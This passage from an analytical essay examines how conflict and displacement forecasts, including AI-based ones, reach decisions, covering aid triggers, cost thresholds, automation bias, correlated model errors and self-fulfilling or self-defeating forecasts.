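Other RAND researchers give forecasts a more modest role. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends forecasting as a complement to established analytic methods, mainly because it adds rigour and expresses uncertainty better. On that view, an analyst would start from the 20 percent and then ask whether secret reporting, say on quarrels among Revolutionary Guard commanders, should raise or lower it.

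The table separates what is known about the use of each system from who vouches for it.

| System | Reported use | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| CIA's AI-written report | One report, subject unknown | The agency's deputy director |
| CIA's simulated leaders | In development for about two years | Press reports |
| CAST | UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry | The Economist, and one user at the UN |
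| VIEWS | The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the EU's diplomatic service | The Economist, and the same user |
| "Prediction hub" at the German military's university in Munich | Will serve the defence ministry | The project's chief early-warning data scientist |
| RAND's ISF | No government user named | RAND |

The UN user's account is the most credible because he is not selling anything and is partly critical. But none of these accounts, including his, describes a decision that a forecast changed.

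Better forecasts might not always affect decisions. *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that American intelligence was very good at finding targets in the Iran war but had little influence on White House decisions. If that is right, even a perfectly calibrated probability of regime change might have made no difference. The CIA is adopting AI anyway. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist" and that the CIA has to move fast.

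### Aid released on a forecast

Anticipatory action is aid that an agency releases in response to a forecast, before a crisis. It requires a trigger, a plan and funding, all agreed in advance. A trigger is a rule such as "pay if the forecast gives at least a 50 percent chance that the river will pass this level within ten days". In July 2020, the UN's emergency fund released about 5 million dollars before floods peaked in Bangladesh because river forecasts had passed thresholds set earlier. Setting the rule beforehand avoids a debate about whether a flood is bad enough to justify aid, which can otherwise last until the flood arrives.

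Most aid triggers concern floods, droughts and storms. Triggers for conflict are much harder to design because political tension has no equivalent of river gauges and decades of measurements. The previous sections also showed how rarely a model can pick out a new war. A government may also object to a trigger that amounts to a public prediction of its collapse.

Corrado Scognamillo, who works in UNDP's crisis-risk unit in New York, told The Economist that his team considers only three publicly available models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only where strife is already under way. He considers all of the models unreliable for predicting the onset of a new conflict, because the data often miss what sets off a crisis. For instance, growing inequality may matter less than a change in how people perceive it. His judgement closely matches the test results, and it comes from someone who would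 benefit if the models were better.

#### The forecast of 304,362 people

On 1 April 2026 the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency, forecast that 304,362 Somalis would have to leave their homes between April and June because of drought, flooding or conflict. According to The Economist, it was the first forecast from a newly upgraded set of models. IOM's *Movement Projections Overview* (2024) explains how the earlier version worked:

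1. A statistical model relates past displacement to indicators such as conflict and climate.
2. Analysts write a scenario for those indicators over the coming months.
3. The model converts the scenario into a number of displaced people, on the assumption that the old relationship still holds.

A forecast of this kind can fail because the scenario was wrong or because people no longer move in the way they used to.

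On 20 April, when less than a quarter of the forecast period had passed, Eva Nyaga, an IOM data scientist, said the forecast might be only a few percent off. A chart in *Refugees and Internally Displaced People* (2026), from the UN refugee agency UNHCR, shows about 217,000 new displacements from April to June, which would make the forecast 40 percent too high. IOM and UNHCR may count displacements differently, so the true error could be larger or smaller.

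The model's error of 87,000 people was smaller than simple rules would have produced. Monitors had recorded about 511,000 displacements in January to March, so a forecast of no change would have been too high by 294,000. Repeating the figure for the same months of 2025, 76,000, would have been too low by 141,000. This suggests the model had some skill, though one quarter in one country is thin evidence, and a range would have conveyed the uncertainty better than a figure precise to the last person.

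The displacement counts used to check the forecast are also uncertain. According to Arab News' *Drought displaces tens of thousands in Somalia*, IOM had surveyed only 5 of the country's 90 districts in April, and one of its coordinators estimated the national total at around 300,000. Another count put displacement by drought at about 475,000 for the first quarter alone. The gap between these two figures is twice the gap between the forecast and the UNHCR count.

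Events also departed from the scenarios. IOM's *Drought displaces nearly 62,000 in Somalia as climate shocks intensify* (2026) projected that drought would displace nearly 125,000 more people in the second quarter even with normal or better rain. The rains were poor. The Food Security Portal (2026) reports that 6 million Somalis faced high levels of acute food insecurity in those months, over half a million more than first projected, partly because the war in the Middle East had pushed up food prices. Yet recorded displacement was lower than expected. Poor rains may have reduced flooding, which had displaced more Somalis than any other cause in earlier years, but monitors may also have missed people.

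A bigger test is under way in Somalia, where IOM and the Danish Refugee Council project that 874,319 people will be displaced between October and December, 92 percent of them by flooding (allAfrica, *Nearly 874,000 Face Flood Displacement in Somalia*, 2026). That forecast depends mostly on rain and rivers, so even an accurate result will show little about how well the models predict displacement caused by conflict.

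#### Warnings without money

The April forecast was public for months, but much of the help did not come. In late August, allAfrica's *Hunger Crisis Threatens Somalia As Floods Come On Top of Drought* (2026) quoted Jan Egeland, head of the Norwegian Refugee Council, who had just visited displacement camps in Kismayo. He said entire communities had been "waiting months without any help". Donors had cut aid to Somalia sharply that year, so a more accurate forecast would have done little for the people in those camps.

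News coverage affects who gets aid. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied the American response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't change how much help disaster victims need, so the most likely explanation is that they reduced news coverage of the disasters and officials responded to that coverage.

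The study is old and concerns natural disasters, so it doesn't show that news coverage distorts responses to forecasts of conflict. But if coverage does have this effect, countries such as Myanmar and South Sudan are at a disadvantage in two ways, because thin coverage gives forecasters less to work from and also reduces public pressure to act on a correct warning. Triggers agreed in advance partly remedy this, because they commit the money before anyone knows what other news will compete for attention.

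### When a warning is worth acting on

Acting on a warning pays on average if

probability × effectiveness × avoidable loss > cost.

Suppose that a crisis in a district would cause 50 million dollars of avoidable loss, that early aid would cost 5 million, and that the aid would prevent the loss half the time. If the crisis were certain, aid would save 25 million on average, so it is worth its cost when the probability of a crisis exceeds 5 ÷ 25, or 20 percent. At a risk of 30 percent, aid saves 7.5 million on average, more than it costs. At 10 percent, it saves only 2.5 million, and the agency would do better to wait.

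Suppose the country has 90 districts. A well-calibrated model gives 10 of them a 40 percent chance of crisis, 20 a 25 percent chance and 60 a 5 percent chance, so 12 crises will happen on average if nobody acts. The table shows the average result of different cutoffs, with money in millions of dollars.

| Aid goes to | Crises warned of | False alarms | Crises missed | Cost of aid | Losses from crises | Total |
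|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Districts at 40% | 4 | 6 | 8 | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| Districts at 25% or more | 9 | 21 | 3 | 150 | 375 | 525 |
| Every district | 12 | 78 | 0 | 450 | 300 | 750 |

The best policy sends aid to every district with a forecast above 20 percent, although 21 of its 30 warnings are false. Lowering the cutoff would give warning of three more crises but add 57 false alarms. An agency that judged its forecasters by their false alarms would choose the second row and lose 25 million more than necessary.

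The level of risk that justifies acting also depends on the action. If sending a few staff to reopen a warehouse costs 1 million and works equally well, it is worth the money at any risk above 4 percent. So a list of countries like the Political Instability Task Force's, where about 7 percent of warnings came true, can justify cheap preparations but not an evacuation.

The least reliable number in the calculation is usually the aid's effectiveness. If the aid works a quarter of the time instead of half, the threshold doubles to 40 percent, and if it works a tenth of the time, it is never worth the cost. Poor calibration can also lead the agency to spend money on aid that isn't worth it. If districts rated at 25 percent actually have a crisis 15 percent of the time, each payment there loses 1.25 million on average, and the agency may need years to discover this.

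#### Mueller and Rauh's framework

*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, by the economists behind Conflict Forecast, applies this reasoning to preventing armed conflict by assigning a cost to each of the four possible results of a forecast. A missed outbreak costs the full damage of a conflict, set at 100 billion dollars. A false alarm costs only the intervention, set at 1 billion for a month. A correct warning costs the intervention plus the damage of the conflict if the intervention fails, which averages 76 billion if interventions work one time in four. Continued peace without a warning costs nothing.

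The rule above gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (0.25 × 100), or 4 percent. Mueller and Rauh found that the lowest-cost cutoff for their own monthly forecasts from January 2005 to August 2020 was 4.7 percent. If interventions work only one time in twenty, the rule gives 20 percent, and they found a cutoff close to that. This close agreement suggests that the model's probabilities are about right at those levels. When interventions work less often, fewer of them should be worth making, about 10 a month worldwide instead of 25.

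With the more effective interventions, about 16 percent of warnings preceded an outbreak, and prevention saved $13 trillion over the whole period, though that total should not be taken literally.

In the model, an outbreak is any change from a month with no deaths in armed conflict to a month with at least one, so a single deadly bombing can qualify. The data contain 2,112 outbreaks. The assumed average loss of 100 billion dollars suits a war like Syria's, whose economic losses the World Bank estimated at 226 billion up to the end of 2016, but most outbreaks in the data are much smaller. If the average loss were 10 billion, the threshold for acting on a warning would rise to 40 percent, and few of the warnings would be worth acting on.

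Twenty-five interventions a month at $1 billion each would cost $300 billion a year, more than rich countries spend on all official development aid. No government has the option of intervening on that scale. The paper presents these figures as an illustration and acknowledges that good estimates of what prevention costs, and how often it works, are hard to find.

The framework is more convincing about the tendency to focus on countries that have just had a war. The risk of renewed violence is close to 40 percent in the month after fighting stops, and almost 90 percent of outbreaks come within two years of the previous conflict. In countries at peace for more than ten years, the monthly risk is about 0.2 percent, so it has to rise more than twentyfold before the 4.7 percent rule recommends any action. A policymaker who follows the rule will therefore spend most of the money on countries already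 widely seen as at risk.

Two cases show how hard it can be to label a forecast a mistake. In Lesotho in 2014, the estimated risk rose during a political crisis that included gunfire and an alleged coup attempt. UCDP recorded no outbreak, so the warning counts as a false alarm, though it would have been useful to an embassy. In Belarus, the model gave no warning before August 2020, when UCDP recorded an outbreak, and the risk estimate jumped only afterwards.

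### How a probability changes on its way to a decision

All of these calculations assume that the decision-maker receives the forecaster's number and treats it as a probability. Often neither is true.

#### Fluent text

People read verbal probabilities very differently. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

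Language models add to this problem because their prose reads equally well whether the evidence is strong or weak. A human analyst with two unreliable sources tends to write a short, hesitant paragraph, and an experienced reader notices the hesitancy. Suppose a model's estimates of the chance that a regime will collapse this year range from 8 to 35 percent across several runs and average 20 percent. A drafting assistant could summarize them as "there is a credible risk of collapse this year, driven by inflation and splits in the elite". That summary omits both the range and the 80 percent chance that the regime will not collapse.

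*The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that generative AI does passably when it has plenty of reliable sources, but that questions worth an intelligence analyst's time usually come with incomplete and contradictory information. Keeping the numerical forecast and its range beside the text until it reaches the final reader would be an easy partial fix.

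#### A false report about a Chinese ship

The best-known recent case of an AI error spreading through an intelligence system involved a report about a ship's cargo, not a forecast of instability. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that the intelligence report circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, and described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* adds that armed troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. An analyst at a special operations command then discovered that the report had been produced with AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

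The details may change, because CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. The command responsible for American forces in the region did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It is still plausible that an uncertain identification was passed on as fact to planners who apparently didn't know it came from a chatbot. A person caught the error, but very late.

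#### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to a machine's output over other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The volunteers with the aid monitored less well than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

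In a more recent experiment closer to military work, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a person (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Officials who have used a chatbot for a year but never studied its errors may well fall into the middle group. But the participants were members of the public, and trained analysts with time to check their sources may behave differently.

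Forecasting without language models is not obviously safer. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over many years, and simple statistical rules outperformed them. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, gave people a language model to consult while they made forecasts. Their accuracy improved by about a quarter compared with a control group whose older model offered no numerical forecasts. An assistant that the researchers had deliberately made overconfident also helped. The study used general forecasting questions, so the result doesn't transfer directly to coups, but it is evidence against the idea that people simply adopt a model's faults.

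*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved on the better of the two when people were stronger than the AI, and did worse when the AI was stronger. Officials' adjustments may therefore often worsen forecasts of escalation in an existing war, where simple models are fairly good. Models are weak at forecasting new wars, so country specialists should have more freedom to overrule them there. An agency can test whether its staff improve the forecasts by having them write down their own probability before they see the model's, then scoring both.

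#### The same mistake in several capitals

Governments and aid agencies often seek a second forecast, but agreement between the two is reassuring only if their errors are independent. If three models each miss 20 percent of onsets of instability independently, all three miss the same onset less than 1 percent of the time. If they were all trained on the same data and make identical errors, all three miss it 20 percent of the time, so consulting three models is no better than consulting one.

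The few systems that institutions use overlap a good deal. UNDP uses both CAST and VIEWS. The Dutch foreign ministry uses CAST and also supports the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model, which the council developed with IBM. The council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) lists 148 indicators from 18 open data sources as inputs. Such models are built differently, but they all lack data on massacres that no reporter covered.

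Language models may be worse in this respect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. These were exam-style questions, and nobody has published the same measurement for forecasts of coups or wars.

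The CIA plans to buy from several AI companies because, Ellis said, the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it, according to Defense One. Having several suppliers protects the agency if one withdraws its model or limits how the CIA may use it, but Kim and colleagues' evidence suggests that it protects much less against errors that the models share. A forecast adds more independent information when it draws on something the others lack, such as a local monitoring network, a country specialist or a model that uses only death counts. An official who receives three matching warnings about Chad should ask what data and which language model produced each one before treating them as three separate pieces of evidence.

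## How forecasts change what they predict

People who read a forecast of civil war can make the war more or less likely by acting on it. Researchers call a forecast performative when it changes the chance of the event it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did.

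Forecasts of instability can feed back on themselves through four loops:

- Prevention: a warning leads officials to act, the crisis doesn't come, and the warning looks like a false alarm.
- Flight: a warning drives out investors, aid staff or residents, and their departure helps bring the crisis on.
- Monitoring: a warning leads reporters and data projects to watch a country more closely, so they record more events, and the next forecast rises.
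- Recycling: later models train on a published forecast or find it in a search, and their own forecasts move towards it.

Prevention and flight change events in the country. Monitoring and recycling may change nothing there except the evidence that the next forecast uses.

### A warning that prevents the crisis

Suppose a model gives a country a 30 percent chance of an army mutiny within a year. In response, donors pay the soldiers' overdue wages, and no mutiny occurs. Evaluators record the forecast as a false alarm, and developers add that year to the training data. Unless the data also include the payment, the new model will underestimate the risk from unpaid soldiers and give a weaker warning next time.

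The political scientist Idean Salehyan pointed out that once someone has acted on a conflict warning, nobody can tell a prevented war from a false alarm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes the same problem in models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. If a high score leads to a follow-up visit that keeps the patient at home, the prediction looks wrong. But a hospital can compare thousands of patients, while conflict forecasters have far fewer countries close to a mutiny to compare.

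### When no forecast is right

Let *p* be the published forecast and *R(p)* the real risk after people have reacted to it. *R(p)* is the same for every forecast if nobody reacts. When people do react, a forecast is stable if *p = R(p)*, meaning that it matches the real risk after their reaction.

In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a stable forecast always exists if *R* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the risk jump. Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting risk on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 100 percent. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal where the forecast equals the risk.

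When officials act only on forecasts above a cutoff, the actual risk jumps at that cutoff. Suppose a country's risk is 30 percent if nobody acts and 15 percent if officials do. If officials act on any forecast above 20 percent, the threshold in the previous section's aid example, the risk is 30 percent for forecasts up to 20 percent and 15 percent for higher ones.

| Forecast | What officials do | Real risk |
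|---|---|---|
| 30% | Act | 15% |
| 21% | Act | 15% |
| 20% | Nothing | 30% |
| 15% | Nothing | 30% |

If officials act only when a forecast exceeds 20 percent, and acting lowers the risk of instability from 30 percent to 15 percent, no forecast they receive can be correct, even from a forecaster who knows everything about the country and its officials. This happens only because the cutoff lies between the two risks. With a cutoff of 10 percent, a forecast of 15 percent would lead to action and be correct, and with a cutoff of 35 percent, a forecast of 30 percent would lead to no action and be correct.

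#### What retraining does

Developers usually respond to bad forecasts by retraining the model on newer data. Suppose a model covers many similar districts, so that each year's results show the actual crisis rate, and developers retrain it only on the latest year. If the model forecasts a rate of 30 percent, officials act, and 15 percent of districts have a crisis. The next forecast is then 15 percent, so officials don't act, and the rate returns to 30 percent. The forecasts keep alternating between 30 and 15 percent, and each is wrong by 15 points.

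Training on all past years makes the forecasts look better without improving them. Starting from one year at 30 percent risk, they run 30, 22.5, 20, 22.5, 21, 20 and so on. Officials act in two years out of three, and the long-run crisis rate is 20 percent, very close to the average forecast. A simple calibration check would therefore show almost no error, even though the real risk is 15 percent in years when officials act and 30 percent in years when they don't.

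More careful tests can mislead as well. A common one plots outcomes against forecasts and checks whether the slope is 1. With the alternating forecasts, a forecast of 30 precedes a rate of 15 and a forecast of 15 precedes a rate of 30, so the slope is −1. An evaluator might conclude that the model's warnings were backwards, although officials were right to act on them. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) derives the more general result that when policymakers respond to forecasts and the forecaster is unsure how strongly, even the best forecasts have predictable errors, and the slope can be negative.

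Officials don't all switch at 20 percent. Suppose their chance of acting rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 15 percent to 100 percent at a forecast of 25 percent. A forecast of 21 percent is then stable, because officials act 60 percent of the time and the average risk is 30 − 0.6 × 15 = 21 percent. Repeated retraining still doesn't settle there. Starting from a forecast of 22 percent, successive rounds of retraining give 19.5, 23.3, 17.6 and 26.1 percent, after which the forecasts alternate between 15 and 30 percent again.

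Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining settles on stable forecasts. Besides technical conditions on how the model measures error, the main requirement is that a small change in the model changes the data only a little. If the officials' chance of acting rose gradually, from zero at a forecast of 0 percent to certainty at 40 percent, the forecasts would settle at about 22 percent in a few rounds. Firm triggers, which make anticipatory action quick, are therefore the hardest responses for forecasts to account for.

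A forecaster can formally avoid the problem by choosing forecasts partly at random. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that such forecasts can always be calibrated on average, even when people react abruptly. In the example, the forecaster could say 20 percent a third of the time and 20.1 percent the rest of the time. The average risk would be 20 percent, so the forecasts would look perfect to anyone who treated the two numbers as the same. But chance would decide which districts got help, and the forecasts would give no information about which were in more danger. Perdomo makes the same objection, showing that such forecasts can pass every calibration check of this kind and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

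### A warning that helps bring the crisis on

A forecast of unrest can make unrest more likely by causing money and people to leave. For example, a bank might read that a country has a 40 percent chance of serious unrest and call in its loans, while an airline cancels flights and an aid agency sends its foreign staff home. Jobs and services then disappear, and the government runs short of money to pay its police.

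Forecasts can cause the outcomes that make them correct. Suppose a country's risk of instability is 10 percent, but a forecast above 20 percent would scare off enough money to raise it to 40 percent. Forecasts of 10 and 40 percent are then both stable, meaning that each matches the risk that follows from it. The record of a model that forecasts 40 percent will look accurate, but it will never show that a forecast of 10 percent would also have been accurate and left the country safer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, because the data that follow never contradict them.

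A forecast can trigger capital flight only if investors see it, as they would a betting price on every news site but not a secret memo. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that a forecast becomes self-fulfilling only if it is common knowledge, so that traders, journalists and donors act on it and expect others to do the same. The effect is strongest when the audience also decides the outcome, as investors do in a run on a currency. A betting site is less likely to influence colonels planning a coup. A prominent forecast can also spur people who want to prevent the outcome to act.

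#### Ukraine before the invasion

In early 2022 Western governments publicly warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. On 28 January President Volodymyr Zelensky told foreign journalists that describing an invasion as imminent was hurting Ukraine's economy (Kossov, 2022, *Zelensky calls on other countries, media to not cause fear*).

Foreigners cut their holdings of Ukrainian-currency bonds from 3.3 to 2.85 billion dollars during January 2022, according to *Risks to the Ukrainian economy caused by Russian pressure* (Matuszak, 2022). International insurers, including Lloyd's, stopped covering war risks for planes in Ukrainian airspace, and several airlines suspended flights. The clearest sign that forecasts themselves had an effect came on Monday 14 February. After weekend reports that war was very likely within days, the central bank spent 377 million dollars in the first hour of trading to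 support the currency.

The rest is harder to attribute, because Russia was also obstructing Ukraine's ports with naval exercises, and a cyberattack had briefly shut down internet banking at two large banks. The government put its losses from the invasion reports at 2 to 3 billion dollars a month, an estimate that Matuszak considered many times too high. The crisis also brought Ukraine financial support, including a pledge of 1 billion dollars in American loan guarantees and 1.2 billion euros from the European Union.

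None of this made Russia invade, so the case supports only the first half of the loop, in which a warning drives money out. It also shows a government holding back a warning for fear of that effect. In The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky explains why government didn’t warn Ukrainians about Russian invasion*, Zelensky argues that a warning would have caused panic and mass departures, and that Russia would then have taken the country in three days. He is defending his own decision, and nobody can test his claim. The decision hurt Ukrainians who would have left or stocked up on medicine if they had known.

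#### Aid cuts and credit ratings

The sudden shutdown of USAID in January 2025 provides evidence for the other half of the loop, from departure to violence. Harris Public Policy's *Sudden USAID Cuts Fueled Rising Conflict Across Africa, New Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 870 African regions from March 2024 to November 2025. Regions that had depended heavily on the agency's projects had about 12.3 percent more conflict events and 7.3 percent more battles after the cuts. In the 11 months before, their conflict trends had not differed from those of other regions, which makes it more likely that the cuts caused the increase. The increase was smaller in countries with stronger institutional limits on the executive.

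No forecast prompted the aid shutdown, which hit projects across a continent at once. An agency would probably do less damage by moving its foreign staff out of one country for a month while local staff kept running the clinics. The study also counts events, many in places already at war, so it doesn't show that losing aid starts wars in peaceful countries.

Credit ratings are the closest thing to a forecast that investors are known to follow, and governments' ratings help determine what their countries pay to borrow. *Investigating the Impact of US Sovereign Credit Rating Downgrade* (2024) summarises earlier studies of these ratings. One found that rating changes moved share prices in five Asian countries, and another linked ratings to foreign investment in Turkey. But ratings estimate the chance that a government won't repay its debts. Agencies also often downgrade a country because of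 bad news that investors have already seen, so an investor who leaves after a downgrade may be reacting to the news rather than the rating.

Forecasters' reactions to their own mistakes could strengthen this feedback loop. According to *Reconstruction Rating Model of Sovereign Debt by Logical Analysis of Data* (2020), rating agencies failed to foresee the East Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s and afterwards became more willing to downgrade risky countries. A forecaster who has just missed a war has the same reason to warn more often. Any capital flight that followed would hurt countries that had nothing to do with the mistake.

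Other versions of the loop are plausible but hypothetical. In Salehyan's example, a predicted North Korean attack leads South Korea, Japan and the United States to put warships on alert. North Korea sees the alert as a threat, and war becomes more likely. GESDA's *Predictive peacebuilding* suggests that a prediction of war could raise tensions by making residents flee, but it gives no actual example. Governments can also respond to a forecast of unrest with a crackdown, which the next section covers.

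### More monitoring, more recorded violence

A forecast of violence can raise later forecasts by drawing more monitoring, even if the violence doesn't change. Suppose a district has 100 clashes every month and local reporters record 40 of them. After a forecast identifies the district as a hot spot, a newspaper posts a correspondent there and an aid group starts sending in reports. Recorded clashes rise to 56 a month, an increase of 40 percent. A model that uses recent events will then forecast more violence, and anyone who checks the original warning against the same record will judge it correct.

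A reassuring forecast may also lower the next one. Editors may respond to it by bringing their correspondents home, which leaves less reporting for the model to use. Over several years, this would widen the differences in news coverage between countries, which an earlier section described.

It is uncertain whether forecasts redirect reporters, but conflict data clearly depend on who is reporting. ACLED's event data for Africa begin in 1997 but are sparse before 2002, and *The Dispossessed* (2026), a study of land deals, concludes that a lack of recorded events in those years more likely reflects missing reports than calm. A model trained on the whole series would treat a later increase in reporting as a rise in violence. The new newspaper that ACLED adopted as a source in Chiapas has the same effect on a smaller scale.

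If closer attention also speeds up the reports from one country, its last few weeks will look more violent than its neighbour's, even if both eventually have the same totals. Razakason and Racek (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, studied a year of ACLED's weekly releases for Africa. More than half of events appeared within two weeks, but events in countries with more restrictive politics and media tended to take longer, and deadlier events appeared sooner.

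The loop should be weaker for forecasts of deaths than for forecasts of events, because reporters already tend to notice a massacre. It should also fade once monitors record nearly every clash, since more monitors can't add many and recorded violence stops rising. Forecasters can test for the loop by recalculating the trend using only sources that covered the country before the warning. If the rise disappears, the extra reporting probably caused it.

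### Forecasts built on earlier forecasts

A language model that searches the web for evidence about a country will find other people's forecasts along with the news. Suppose a mistaken article puts the chance of a coup at 30 percent. Three systems would each estimate 10 percent from the evidence alone, but each averages that estimate with the mean of the forecasts already published. The first publishes 20 percent, the second 17.5 and the third about 16. An official who sees these four forecasts, all well above 10 percent, may think they were made independently.

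Language models rely heavily on forecasts they are given, as the Forecasting Research Institute showed by testing them with and without the market price. Relying on the price helped in those tests because it was usually a good guide. A careless article about a coup can influence a model just as much without any evidence to support it.

Forecasts can also influence later forecasts, more slowly, by entering the text used to train new models. One forecast is a tiny part of a model's training text, but it may be a noticeable share of the text about the Central African Republic. That text is probably lopsided too, because journalists cover coups and warnings of coups but seldom report a year later that no coup took place. Fybish and Susnjak's review describes a similar problem in lending, where a bank has repayment data only for the people its earlier model approved, so the next model learns nothing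 about those the earlier one rejected. They add that when predictions become inputs to later predictions, the effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time.

Developers can remove other forecasts from the model's search results, or run the model with and without them and compare its answers. Removing them from the training text is harder, since a news story about Sudan may mention a forecast only in passing.

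### Whether anyone acts on warnings

If officials ignore most warnings, prevention makes forecasts only slightly less accurate. In the example where acting on a warning cuts the risk from 30 to 15 percent, officials who act on only one warning in five reduce the average risk to 27 percent, close to the forecast of 30.

There is a lot of evidence that governments often ignore warnings. In *Follow the Money*, Rotmann, Li and Stoffel (2021) examined whether major Western donors changed their spending before six crises for which public warnings were available at least a year ahead. They found no sign of preventive action before the 2008 war in Georgia, the 2012 rebellion in Mali, Islamic State's advance in Iraq or the war that began in Ukraine in 2014. In Myanmar and Burkina Faso, the spending was consistent with a limited response. Worldwide spending on prevention in 2019 was roughly 650 to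 820 million euros, compared with the 2.1 to 4.2 billion a year needed according to a UN and World Bank model.

These six cases can't show how often warnings fail, because the researchers chose crises that happened, which excludes any that a warning prevented. The data also cover only development aid, not ministers' phone calls and visits, which Rotmann and colleagues say are key to prevention.

Repeated warnings did not prevent the massacre in El Fasher, Sudan. In July 2023, Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab, which studies satellite images and open sources, concluded that the RSF, a paramilitary force, would probably attack the city. Raymond (2026), in *Written Testimony*, told a British parliamentary committee that the lab he directs published nearly 70 reports during the siege and briefed the UK foreign ministry more than two dozen times from July 2023. The city fell in October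 2025, and the UN's human rights office concluded that at least 6,000 people died in the first six days. Raymond is describing his own campaign, but Gavin (2026), in *Failure to Act in Sudan (Again)*, agrees that there were many warnings and that they "made no difference", and saw the same pattern forming around El Obeid, another Sudanese city.

Some formal alerts lead donors to send more aid. *Hearing the Alarm* (Kim, 2026) studied aid to Afghanistan's 34 provinces from 2017 to 2022, when 19 of them entered the "emergency" phase of an international hunger scale for the first time. Aid rose quickly after the alert, but the increase faded after the first few months and fell far short of what people needed. Aid did not rise in the same way after fighting, drought or a jump in food prices, which suggests that donors were responding to the alert itself. The measurement is rough, since only 22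 percent of the aid records named a province. The finding also may not apply to forecasts of state collapse, because hunger is easier to see and less politically awkward.

Institutions explain part of the difference. The European Union's security research institute, EUISS (2024), calls the lack of mechanisms for sustained preventive action the weak spot of the EU's early-warning system. *Warning Without Response*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, blames the lack of response on limited political will, inertia and unclear responsibility, and adds that warnings often come when the crisis is already imminent. Rotmann and colleagues estimate that a donor needs 3 to 12 months to start or adapt a prevention project, so a model's warning one month ahead comes too late for most of these projects.

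Even if governments ignore forecasts, the other loops can still work. In The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, a private-sector forecaster recalls that companies acted on warnings about Ukraine before the 2022 invasion, while governments imposed their most important sanctions only afterwards. The insurers and airlines that left in February fit that account. If this is typical, forecasts prompt some people to leave before they prompt others to help, and publishing them may do more harm than a study of official responses would show.

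Forecasts could also prevent more of the crises they predict as aid agencies rely more on automatic triggers, which release aid without depending on an official who might ignore the warning. The track record of past forecasts would then be a worse guide to how later ones turn out.

### Conditional forecasts and how to score them

A conditional forecast gives a separate risk for each action that might follow, such as 30 percent without mediation and 15 percent with it. Both estimates stay right whatever officials do, and officials can see how much mediation would help, which they couldn't learn from a single number.

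*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) specifies when a forecast conditional on an action can stay accurate after it is published. The forecast must affect the outcome only through that action, and anything else that influences both the action and the outcome must be taken into account. If publishing "30 percent without mediation" also makes investors leave, the forecast affects the outcome in a second way and may be wrong again. The forecaster could add the investors' reaction to the list of conditions, but the list soon becomes long, and each entry needs its own data.

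The effect of intervention is hard to estimate because officials tend to act where the danger is greatest. Suppose donors help the 10 riskiest districts, cutting their risk of crisis from 40 to 20 percent, and don't help 90 others whose risk is 5 percent. Crises would then occur in about 20 percent of the helped districts and 5 percent of the rest. A model that didn't account for the districts' initial risk would wrongly estimate that help quadruples the risk.

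In *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*, Mueller, Rauh and Ruggieri linked a conflict forecast for the UK foreign ministry to a second module that lets officials simulate interventions and compare strategies. The results can be only as good as the assumptions about how well interventions work.

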